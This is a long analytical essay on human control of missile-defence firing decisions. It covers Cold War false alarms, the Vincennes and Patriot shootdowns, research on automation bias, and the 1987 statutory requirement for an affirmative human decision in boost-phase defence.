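Parnas said he didn't expect the next 20 years of research to make the job possible. Forty years later, some of his supporting arguments look weaker. Programs of ten million lines are no longer remarkable, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is several times larger. AI models now write working programs from ordinary English descriptions, which is far more than he expected of automatic programming. McCarthy's confidence in proof also looks much more justified than it did in 1985. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a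 computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, and AI can now write long proofs that a computer checks step by step.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification describes the wrong decoy, the program will be provably correct and still miss the warhead. Parnas made this point in 1985. No advance in programming can solve the problem, because the specification depends on facts that the opponent keeps secret.

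Artificial intelligence has changed more than anything else in the dispute. Parnas distrusted programs that followed rules taken from human experts, partly because there were no experts to copy. Modern systems learn from examples, so they may pick up differences between warheads and decoys that no specialist could describe. But nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train them on, and a system trained on simulations learns the designers' assumptions about the enemy.

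Software errors can also be fixed faster now. Operators can send new software to satellites in orbit, and an AI system might find and correct an error within minutes, perhaps even during the midcourse phase of an attack. That would weaken Parnas's claim that nobody could debug the system while it was in use. But a machine would then be rewriting a weapon's controls during a battle, and nobody could test the result, so this kind of repair is a poor argument for leaving people out of the decisions. Attackers can use the same tools to look for flaws.

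The size of the threat may matter more than any of this. SDI had to counter thousands of Soviet warheads, whereas the system that the Congressional Budget Office priced in 2026 would deal with about ten missiles. The Eastport group ruled out full-scale testing, but a country could conceivably test the smaller system by launching ten target missiles at once. Even a successful test, though, would use decoys that the defender's own engineers had designed.

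## What has happened when people supervised fast warning and defence systems?

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems several times falsely reported nuclear attacks, and officers recognised the errors within minutes. Crews in charge of fast defensive weapons have a worse record. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. The warning officers had time to check the reports against a second source of information. The weapon crews had less time and less information to check against, as would a commander with the 28 seconds that SDI planners allowed.

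### The American false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a full-scale Soviet missile attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. It also appeared at the Pentagon, its back-up command post and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

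Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) explains that the attack looked convincing because it was a simulation of the one officers had trained for. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had "inexplicably" passed into the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Nothing on the screen showed that the attack was simulated. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The alert ended after six minutes, according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

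Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning warning of 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call warning of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to the next major alarm, on 3 June 1980.

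That alarm lasted much longer. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, pieced together its timing from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023):

| Time after the first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles from submarines |
| 18 seconds | The screen shows 200 |
| 2 minutes | Bomber crews get the order to board and start their engines |
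| 3 minutes | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 6 minutes | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 24 minutes | A Pentagon officer calls a conference of senior commanders |
| 26 minutes | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

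The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the machine that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD had no screen showing what it was sending, so its officers could not see the numbers that had alarmed the other command posts.

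Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gave three reasons why officers did not believe what their screens showed: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and each command post saw different numbers. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data both directly and through NORAD, so they could compare the two.

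The senators concluded that the people had done their job and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were more worried. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators seem right about the danger of a launch, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps away from sending it to attack, but they were too generous about the speed of the response. Podvig points out that the direct sensor data contradicted the alarm from the start, yet the incident lasted half an hour as officers worked through their checklists. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault, the false missiles reappeared and Strategic Air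 Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

If the order at two minutes had released interceptors, they would have been in flight a minute before NORAD's all-clear. At 28 seconds, the officer on duty would have seen the missile count rise from two to 200 and might not yet have reached anyone by telephone.

After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A trained person could probably compare two adjacent screens in 28 seconds. So a human check can still be useful in a short window, provided that the error arises between the sensor and the screen and the officer can see both versions of the data.

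### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The alarm that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced on 26 September 1983 was harder to judge, because this time the sensor itself was wrong. Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new set of infrared satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a missile base in Montana briefly lined up so that sunlight reflected off the clouds looked like the flame of a rocket.

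Petrov judged the alarm false because it showed only five missiles, and he believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably overstated. Several command posts stood between his bunker and the Soviet leadership, and Soviet plans called for launching missiles only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But under pressure, he correctly rejected the assessment of a computer whose designers were proud of having taken that task away from people.

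Hardly any of Petrov's reasoning would help the commander of a boost-phase defence, which relies on the same kind of infrared satellite and has to fire before ground radar can confirm the satellite's warning. According to Hart and Goldwater, American radars would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. Radar checks settled the 1979 alarm and supported Petrov's judgement in 1983, but for a boost-phase defence they would come after the missiles' engines had stopped.

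Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack does not transfer either. Five reported launches would have satisfied the Office of Technology Assessment's hypothetical rule of firing when a fourth missile rises, if they came close enough together. A person who reasoned like Petrov would have overruled it. But a defence against North Korea, or against an accidental launch, is meant to stop a handful of missiles, so an officer who dismissed five as too few would be dismissing the kind of attack it was built for.

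A second satellite looking from another direction would help, since a cloud cannot reflect the sun into both at once. The Soviet Union apparently added one the following year. Computers can compare two satellites within seconds, so this safeguard suits a fast defence much better than a telephone call does. But it covers only errors that engineers have already thought of. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Borning relates that nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

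### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer the crew's radio warnings. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many targets at once and helps the crew to engage them. Within seven minutes of take-off, the captain, Will Rogers, had fired two missiles and shot the airliner down. He had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

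The crew made two bad mistakes about the aircraft. First, an operator picked up a military identification signal and announced an F-14 fighter. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had left his equipment set to the airport's distance instead of moving it with the target, so he may have picked up another plane's signal. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 identification.

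Then a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) put the time between the first such report and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds, almost exactly SDI's window for a decision. Nobody corrected the error in that time, though one look at successive altitude readings would have exposed it. Three other members of the crew supported the report, perhaps because they had heard it from each other.

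Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly throughout. The inquiry suspected stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data", meaning that people who expected an attack interpreted the data as showing one. *The Vincennes incident*, a later Naval Postgraduate School paper, examined another possibility, that computers had swapped the airliner's track number with another aircraft's. A crewman who called up the old number would then have read out the wrong plane's altitude.

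Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that none of these errors was critical. He thought Rogers had no other prudent choice, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was approaching in the middle of a gunfight. This is a reasonable defence of the captain personally, and the Navy had reason to fear hesitation. A year earlier, two Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors before the ship fired a shot. The Navy then made clear to captains that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first.

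But the captain of the nearby frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft and thought it did not behave like a warplane, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

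On the Vincennes, the Aegis system had the aircraft's altitude right and the crew got it wrong, so the case is a poor example of trusting the machine too much, though people often cite it as one. Someone who favours automation can fairly say that a few lines of code would have reported that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended something similar, showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. But such code would not have identified the aircraft. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

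### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and short-range missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The computer had wrongly classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment was apparently not working, and the battery lacked the communications links that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic.

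The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the target as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped even if the crew had not used the time to think, because the evidence was improving.

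Ten days later, on 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, which the people present thought was only a preparatory step. But the battery was in automatic mode, so its missiles launched once the launchers were ready.

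This is an uncomfortable precedent for a strategic defence in which the main human act is to switch the system on. An officer who thinks that switching it on only prepares it to fire may have authorised it to fire without knowing.

A 2005 Defense Science Board review concluded that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With more than 4,000 missions for every missile, even a very small error rate per aircraft could produce about as many wrong targets as right ones. The board wanted operators to have more control.

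### Why people go along with the machine

People tend to accept a computer's answer and disregard information that contradicts it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, list conditions that encourage it, including fatigue, boredom and long periods of stable operation with little to decide. Missile-defence crews work in such conditions nearly all the time.

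*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes one of the standard experiments on how people use automated aids. Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, and half of them also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the students knew that the aid might not be. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases.

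Experience does not reliably protect people from acting on a false warning. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues put professional airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire warning while every other instrument read normal. All the pilots who faced the warning shut the engine down, although they had said they would want more evidence first. Two-thirds of the pilots later remembered another sign of trouble that had never appeared. Something very similar seems to have happened aboard the Vincennes.

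The experimenters chose moments when the aid was wrong, but an aid that is right 99 times in 100 may still be worth following if the person alone would do worse. The bias also does harm only when people have other information and neglect it. Students with accurate gauges could have done better by checking them. A boost-phase commander may have no other information to check, and trusting the machine too much would then be due more to the system's design than to any failing of the officer.

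Designers can try to keep the operator thinking. Cowen and Williams, who work for a military contractor, prefer "management by consent", in which the machine waits for approval (a person in the loop), to "management by exception", in which it acts unless someone objects (a person on the loop). They also want the display to show each step of the computer's reasoning and make the operator engage with it. But they make an exception for cases where there is almost no time, which is where missile defence most needs their advice.

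### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, proposed in 2026 that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule for operational reasons. The group's analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that in less than five seconds, a person can read a confidence score and press a button but cannot ask what the score leaves out.

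The lower limit comes mostly from research on drivers who take back control of automated cars. ARI reports that drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the traffic, and that their understanding improves with more time, though more slowly after about seven seconds.

In a laboratory experiment, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, and asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and estimate their speeds. Accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving between 7 and 12 seconds, but speed estimates were still improving at 20. The time a person needs therefore depends heavily on what they have to judge, even on an ordinary road. Five seconds may be enough to see roughly where the cars are but not to judge how they are moving.

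The evidence for an upper limit is weaker. ARI cites research in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from enemy when their position data arrived about ten seconds late. That finding concerns old information, so it doesn't show how long a person with fresh information should think. The third piece of evidence is the Tornado shootdown, in which ARI says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. This is hard to reconcile with the British inquiry, which said the crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry was right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired, so their training and the wrong label mattered more than the time they had.

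On paper, SDI's 28 seconds easily pass the five-second test. The comparison with driving suggests that an officer who is already watching could take in a well-designed display in that time, and perhaps notice that two sensors disagree. But it suggests little about whether the officer could judge that an attack is real. The officer sees only what computers have processed, has never experienced a real attack and has to decide whether to believe what the display shows, whereas a driver can see the road directly, has driven for years and is deciding how to steer or brake.

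The proposal probably wouldn't apply to missile defence. ARI exempts weapons that stop incoming rockets and shells, along with "other inbound intercepts", because physics sets the time available and the target is a projectile already in flight. But a computer often classifies the target. The Patriot battery's computer had labelled the Tornado an incoming missile, so the exemption could have covered the accident that ARI uses to argue for the rule.

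### What a mistaken firing would do

A strategic defence that fired on a false alarm, as one might have in June 1980 or September 1983, would waste its interceptors and leave a gap in coverage until the country launched replacements.

Sometimes the sensors detect a real object but the system misidentifies it. In October 1979 an American radar on the Oregon coast picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile from a submarine. A shot at the object would have destroyed a piece of space debris. The false alarm was probably the one described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, during which a White House military aide wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes".

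A defensive shot on 15 March 1980 would have been far more serious. That day a Soviet submarine force fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise, and the possible path of one seemed to reach the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment's hypothetical rule also used four missiles, so a defence following it would have attacked the Soviet exercise if all four had risen within about a minute.

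Those who think such errors tolerable can make a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the harm that firing would prevent if it is, and W the harm done by firing if it isn't. Firing makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × W

If failing to stop an attack on a city is a thousand times worse than destroying an unarmed rocket by mistake, which seems a modest estimate, a chance of about one in a thousand that the attack is real is enough to justify firing. On this view, an officer who insists on being sure is making a mistake, and it makes sense for a computer to fire in doubtful cases. A government that destroys a rocket by mistake can apologise, pay for it and explain what happened over the hotline.

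The calculation is sound, but it doesn't justify firing at every alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections of possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, about 98 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack in a given year is one in a thousand. The average alarm then has about a one in 100,000 chance of being real. Even if L is a thousand times W, the officer or computer needs evidence that makes an attack about a hundred times likelier than the alarm alone does to justify firing. Dozens of flames from known missile fields, seen by two satellites, would easily provide that evidence, but a few flames seen by one satellite might not.

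The more important objection concerns W, the expected loss from a mistaken salvo. If such a salvo has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war as terrible as the attack the defence is meant to stop, W is at least a thousandth of L, the loss from that attack, without counting the rockets fired. The case for tolerating errors depends on that probability, which nobody knows.

A rival could plausibly mistake a salvo of orbital interceptors for the start of an attack. Its satellites could see hundreds of rocket motors igniting in orbit, some of them above its own territory. Its officers might suspect a first strike, because a missile shield is most useful to a country that strikes first and then has to stop only the few missiles that survive. They too would have only a few minutes to decide. If the rival lost satellites or test missiles at the same moment, an innocent explanation would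 be harder to believe.

The record from calmer days is mildly reassuring. Borning reports that when about 100 bomber crews started their engines on 3 June 1980, the Pentagon saw no rise in Soviet readiness. If the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil, it would not have launched because of interceptors that carried no warheads. But the false alarm of November 1979, in which the United States fired nothing, disturbed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev enough that he wrote to Carter calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether alerts on the two sides could set each other off, Pentagon officials would not rule it out.

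In a crisis, unrelated mistakes also begin to look like a pattern. One night in November 1956, Soviet troops were in Hungary, and British and French forces were attacking Egypt. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets over Turkey were a flock of swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations. An American general reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which at the time meant a single massive nuclear attack.

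Pentagon officials expected to give SDI's commander advance authority to fire during periods when a rival would be most likely to answer a mistaken salvo with a nuclear strike.

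## What did Congress require in 1987?

In 1987 Congress barred federal agencies from developing a boost-phase missile defence that could open fire without a human decision. The ban is a single sentence, section 224 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1988 and 1989. It covers fewer kinds of defence than the press reported at the time, and it doesn't mention the president. But it has no expiry date and was still law at the end of 2024.

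### How the amendment passed

Most of that year's fight over SDI was about money and testing. The administration requested $5.9 billion for fiscal 1988, according to Hildreth, and got about two-thirds of it. On 17 September the Senate voted 58 to 38 to set aside a proposal by John Warner that would have lifted the bill's restrictions on testing space-based defences. The roll call is in Voteview's *Key Vote 100th Congress > Senate > Vote 248*.

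Few people noticed the amendment on human control. The Christian Science Monitor reported that congressional aides called it "PTL", for "people that launch". This was presumably a joke about PTL, Jim Bakker's television ministry, which had fallen into scandal that spring. The ministry's initials could also stand for "People That Love".

The Monitor did not name the amendment's sponsor. Senator Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, is the most likely sponsor, because General Abrahamson wrote to him about the amendment. The Congressional Record's *Space Policy* index lists SDI letters from both men on the same page for 18 September 1987, the day after the vote on Warner's proposal. These are probably the letters about human control, in which case Abrahamson gave his opinion while the Senate was still working on the bill.

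The Senate adopted the final version by 86 votes to 9 on 19 November, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 384*, and Reagan signed it on 4 December. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House welcomed the removal or softening of arms-control provisions that the president had opposed, and put SDI funding at $3.9 billion.

Abrahamson told Bumpers that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans, because a man would make the final decision to engage. He gave up little by agreeing to what he already intended to do. Still, the Pentagon's position had become much clearer. In 1983 DARPA had predicted almost complete reliance on automated systems, and in 1984 Robert Cooper had refused to discuss the president's role with the Senate. By 1987 Abrahamson, as head of SDI, was willing to put in writing that a person would decide.

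The letter is good evidence of what the Pentagon was prepared to accept, but it gives little reason to think anyone knew how to put it into practice. A few months later, SDI's own contractors were still trying to find out whether a person could switch the defence on in time.

### The wording

In section 224, the U.S. Congress forbade agencies to "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" any command and control system that would let a strategic defence start firing at ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

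The ban applies to every federal agency, including the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, accounted for about a tenth of the SDI budget request and worked on the X-ray laser. Neighbouring sections on testing and deployment apply only to the Defense Department's money or to the secretary of defense. The ban does not restrict how companies spend their own money. Ford Aerospace, which was paying for its prototype control centre itself in the hope of future contracts, could have designed an automatic version, but no agency could have bought it or helped to develop it.

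The ban applies from the planning stage, before designers can choose a system that leaves a person too little time to decide. Congress relied on the design to make automatic firing impossible and did not regulate how a commander uses a finished defence.

The words "would permit" may be the strictest in the sentence because they apply to what the system can do, whatever its operators intend. Patriot batteries have an automatic mode that crews can turn on or off. A boost-phase defence with a similar mode would arguably break the law even if standing orders forbade its use, unless turning the mode on counts as the human decision.

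Congress required a human decision only to start firing. Once someone has made that decision, computers may choose targets, assign interceptors and order thousands of individual shots. This fits the Office of Technology Assessment's conclusion that no operator could authorise the shots one by one. But Congress did not define when firing starts. SDI planners expected their satellites to defend against later waves of missiles as well as the first, according to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture* (1988). If a second wave is launched an hour after the first, a lawyer could argue either that the defence is already firing and needs no new decision, or that someone has to decide again.

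"Affirmative" means that a person has to act, so silence does not count as consent. Congress set no minimum time for the decision and no standard for the information behind it, so an officer who presses the button in the last available second, knowing only what the screen shows, has complied.

Congress also left open who that officer should be. Tsongas and Biden had asked in 1984 whether the president would have a part in the decision, but section 224 guarantees only that some person will. The omission looks deliberate, because the preceding section, on giving SDI technology to the Soviet Union, requires the president to certify that the transfer is in the national interest and Congress to approve it. The phrase "appropriate level of authority" in section 224 left room for a president to delegate the decision to the commander of the defence, as Pentagon officials expected to do in a crisis.

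### Which defences it covers

Section 224 covers only the boost and post-boost phases, so the Monitor was wrong to report that humans would have to initiate the firing of "any strategic defensive system". Congress could have used broader wording, as it did two sections later when it barred the secretary of defense from deploying "any anti-ballistic missile system" without specific authorisation.

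Congress gave no reason in the text for the limit. It probably set the limit because critics most feared that computers would take over in boost-phase defence.

The boundary is awkward in practice because the first warhead is already coasting through space while the last is still aboard the stage that releases them. Section 224 requires a human decision to fire at the stage, but not at a warhead a short distance away. SDI's planners were considering using the same space-based interceptors against both. A single release order would presumably have covered both uses, but a designer could in theory have made one manual and the other automatic.

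Some defensive fire seems to fall outside the section. The planners wanted later versions of the satellites to defend themselves against Soviet anti-satellite weapons. A rocket attacking a satellite isn't obviously a "ballistic missile threat", so the satellites might lawfully have shot at it without human approval. An observer in Moscow could have found it hard to tell this self-defence fire from any other salvo.

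### Four test cases

Suppose first that sensors report a launch, a commander presses one switch, and computers do everything else. This is lawful because the commander took a positive step that led to the firing, even if the whole decision took 28 seconds.

However, the switch has to mean "fire". In 2003, a Patriot commander's order to ready the launchers caused them to fire. The commander acted, but it's hard to call that an affirmative decision to fire. Section 224 therefore gives designers a legal reason to separate the control that readies the launchers from the one that fires them, although Congress didn't explicitly ask for this.

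The hardest case is a defence that somebody switched on days earlier. Its supporters could point out that Congress set no time limit. A president who approves the rule "fire if four missiles rise within a minute" has certainly made a decision of some kind.

The stronger argument is that switching the system on beforehand does not satisfy section 224. If it did, however early it happened, the section would forbid almost nothing, because somebody has to switch on every machine. The sentence is about what starts the firing, and here a computer starts it when it counts the fourth missile. Abrahamson's letter also supports this reading, since he expected the engagement decision to come after the Soviet launch. His opinion doesn't bind a court, but it suggests what the Pentagon thought it was accepting.

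A defence left on for days probably breaks the law, though a government lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite. Shorter periods are easier to justify. An officer who sees the first missiles rise and authorises the interceptors to fire for the next ten minutes has made a decision about that attack, even if some of the missiles launch afterwards.

A system that fires unless an officer vetoes it is clearly unlawful under section 224, because it can fire without anyone making an affirmative decision. This holds however long the officer has to object. The section therefore forbids a two-minute countdown with a stop button but allows a fire button that must be pressed within ten seconds, even though the countdown might give a person more real control. Congress chose a test that is simple to apply but does little to measure the quality of the decision.

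Section 224 doesn't cover the last case, midcourse or terminal defence, so it would not prevent the Pentagon from making the interceptors in Alaska and California fully automatic, though other rules might. A midcourse defence usually leaves minutes for a decision, so its designers have much less reason to leave people out, which limits the harm from the omission.

### Did it change any design?

In January 1988, a month after Reagan signed the 1987 law, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization told Congress that its first-phase defence would be under "positive man-in-the-loop command and control". A single commander in chief would run it from a command centre in the United States. Computers on every satellite and at every ground site would then carry out the commander's orders.

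This promise went further than the law because it covered the midcourse interceptors as well as the boost-phase ones. But it matched what Abrahamson had already told Bumpers, and the timeline that the Monitor published that month still gave the commander 28 seconds. If the law had changed the design, one would expect the commander to have more time, or the design to include extra interceptors to make up for the delay.

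The Office of Technology Assessment's study a few months later is harder to reconcile with the promise. The Office expected such a defence to run almost completely automatically once someone had placed it on alert for battle. Whether that would have been legal depends on what the alert order included. If it only readied the crews and satellites, someone would still have had to release the weapons. If it also gave permission to fire, the defence would have been switched on in advance, and the law should have forced a change. Nobody had to settle the matter, because SDI never deployed the system.

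### A symbol or a rule?

Section 224 was arguably symbolic. It passed easily, the Pentagon said it changed nothing, and Congress provided no way of checking. The same act required two annual reports on SDI and listed nine items to cover, including talks with allies, Soviet countermeasures and the budget for each project. None of the items is about how a person would make the decision to fire.

It is also unclear who could enforce the ban. Clifford Johnson's defeat suggests that an ordinary citizen would lack standing to sue. Congress could hold hearings or cut off funding, but only if members noticed a violation, and the details of command systems are mostly secret.

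Officials may also try to weaken a condition they find inconvenient, as they did with SDI. In the act for fiscal 1986, Congress required the president to certify, before any defence was deployed, that it could survive an attack and was cost-effective. Weinberger and Abrahamson then argued for replacing cost-effectiveness with "affordability", a less demanding test, as Hildreth noted in 1987. Officials could stretch the phrase "appropriate level of authority" at least as easily.

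The wording of the act suggests that section 224 is binding. When members only wanted to express an opinion, as they did about the MX and Midgetman missiles, they labelled the passage a "sense of Congress". Section 224 begins with "No agency of the Federal Government may", which is the language of a prohibition. It also has no waiver clause, unlike the nearby ban on foreign SDI contracts, which the secretary of defense could set aside by certifying that no American firm could do the work as well for the same price. An administration that wants a fully automatic boost-phase defence therefore has to go back to Congress.

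Section 224 is best read as a binding but narrow rule. It forbids a boost-phase defence that fires by default, and probably one that fires on instructions given days earlier. It does nothing to ensure that the human decision is a good one, since an agency could comply fully and still give an officer only ten seconds and one unreliable sensor.

That core requirement still has some value because it prevents a programme manager who wants to save 30 seconds from quietly removing the human from the design as a technical choice. The manager needs a lawyer's approval and has to explain what the affirmative decision is and who makes it. Tsongas and Biden couldn't get Cooper to answer those questions.

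### Is it still in force?

Section 224 appears to still be law. It is now a note in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The note first appeared under section 2431, which Congress renumbered as section 4205, effective 2022. That section is about budget documents for weapons purchases, so few people would look there for a rule on automated missile defence.

The edition covering laws up to December 2024 shows no amendment or repeal of section 224. The editors summarise the section in the past tense instead of reprinting it, as they do with many instructions that officials carried out long ago. The past tense doesn't mean the ban has lapsed, because editors can't repeal a law. Congress set no end date for section 224, though it put time limits on several neighbouring provisions. The testing restriction applied to money for fiscal 1988 and earlier years, and a research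 centre for SDI could receive federal money for only five years.

Congress has had several chances to remove the human-decision rule, section 224. In 1993 members updated the section on technology transfers to refer to Russia and the other former Soviet states, but left the rule alone. In December 2024 they gathered much of missile-defence law into a new chapter and repealed about a dozen of the old notes, but didn't repeal section 224 or move it into the chapter. It's hard to know whether they meant to keep it or had forgotten about it. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the 2024 act uses a similar phrase, "positive human actions", in a statement of policy about carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A statement of policy is weaker than a ban.

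That edition of the Code predates the defence bills for fiscal 2026 and 2027, so it would not include any change made by either.

In the meantime Congress has repeatedly asked for the kind of defence that section 224 regulates. In 2017 it told the Missile Defense Agency to develop interceptors in space "capable of providing boost-phase defense", if money was available. It asked for a plan covering contracts, costs and a test bed for fire control, but did not mention who would decide to fire. The new chapter of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code opens with a policy that the United States is to defeat missiles "in all phases of flight".

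Section 224 applies to any federal agency and to any strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the two early phases, which describes Golden Dome's planned space-based interceptors well. An administration might argue that the section lapsed when SDI ended, since its heading refers to "SDI architecture" and it sits in a part of the act about that programme. But the sentence under the heading never mentions SDI, and courts generally use a heading to clear up doubtful wording but don't let it override plain wording.

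Stein and colleagues inferred a design from the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate with a 15-second launch delay, which would leave nobody time to make an affirmative decision after an attacking missile took off. If section 224 applies to Golden Dome, that design would be legal only if a decision made beforehand, by switching the defence on, is enough. The Pentagon may, however, choose a slower design.

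## How much of American missile defence is automated today?

Most of American missile defence is already automated, and some systems can fire without anyone approving the shot. A Navy captain can allow a ship's Aegis combat system to do this, and an Army crew can allow a Patriot battery to do the same. The interceptors in Alaska and California, which defend the whole country against intercontinental missiles, still need an order from a person. Golden Dome would connect these systems to one another and to new weapons in orbit. General Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process is automatic.

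### Who fires the systems in service

The ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California rely most on human decisions. Soldiers sit at consoles in Colorado and Alaska around the clock. Computers combine the radar and satellite data, predict where a warhead is going and propose which interceptors to use, but the crew launches only after military operators have judged the threat credible. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance discussion *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, described this as a "guy sitting in the chair" in a central control room. She said that if an enemy launches only one or two missiles, the defence may have 20 minutes for each, which is plenty of time for a person to decide.

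Northern Command is responsible for these interceptors, under the secretary of defense and the president. The detailed rules on who may authorize a launch, and when, are secret. No one steers an interceptor after launch. In the system's first successful intercept test, in 1999, data from the test range brought the interceptor close to its target, and the kill vehicle then guided itself into the target, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

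Aegis gives its crew more choice. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes four settings for using its missiles against aircraft and anti-ship missiles. In Manual, the crew directs each engagement. In Semi-Auto and Auto SM, the computer does progressively more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets criteria the crew set beforehand, unless someone stops it.

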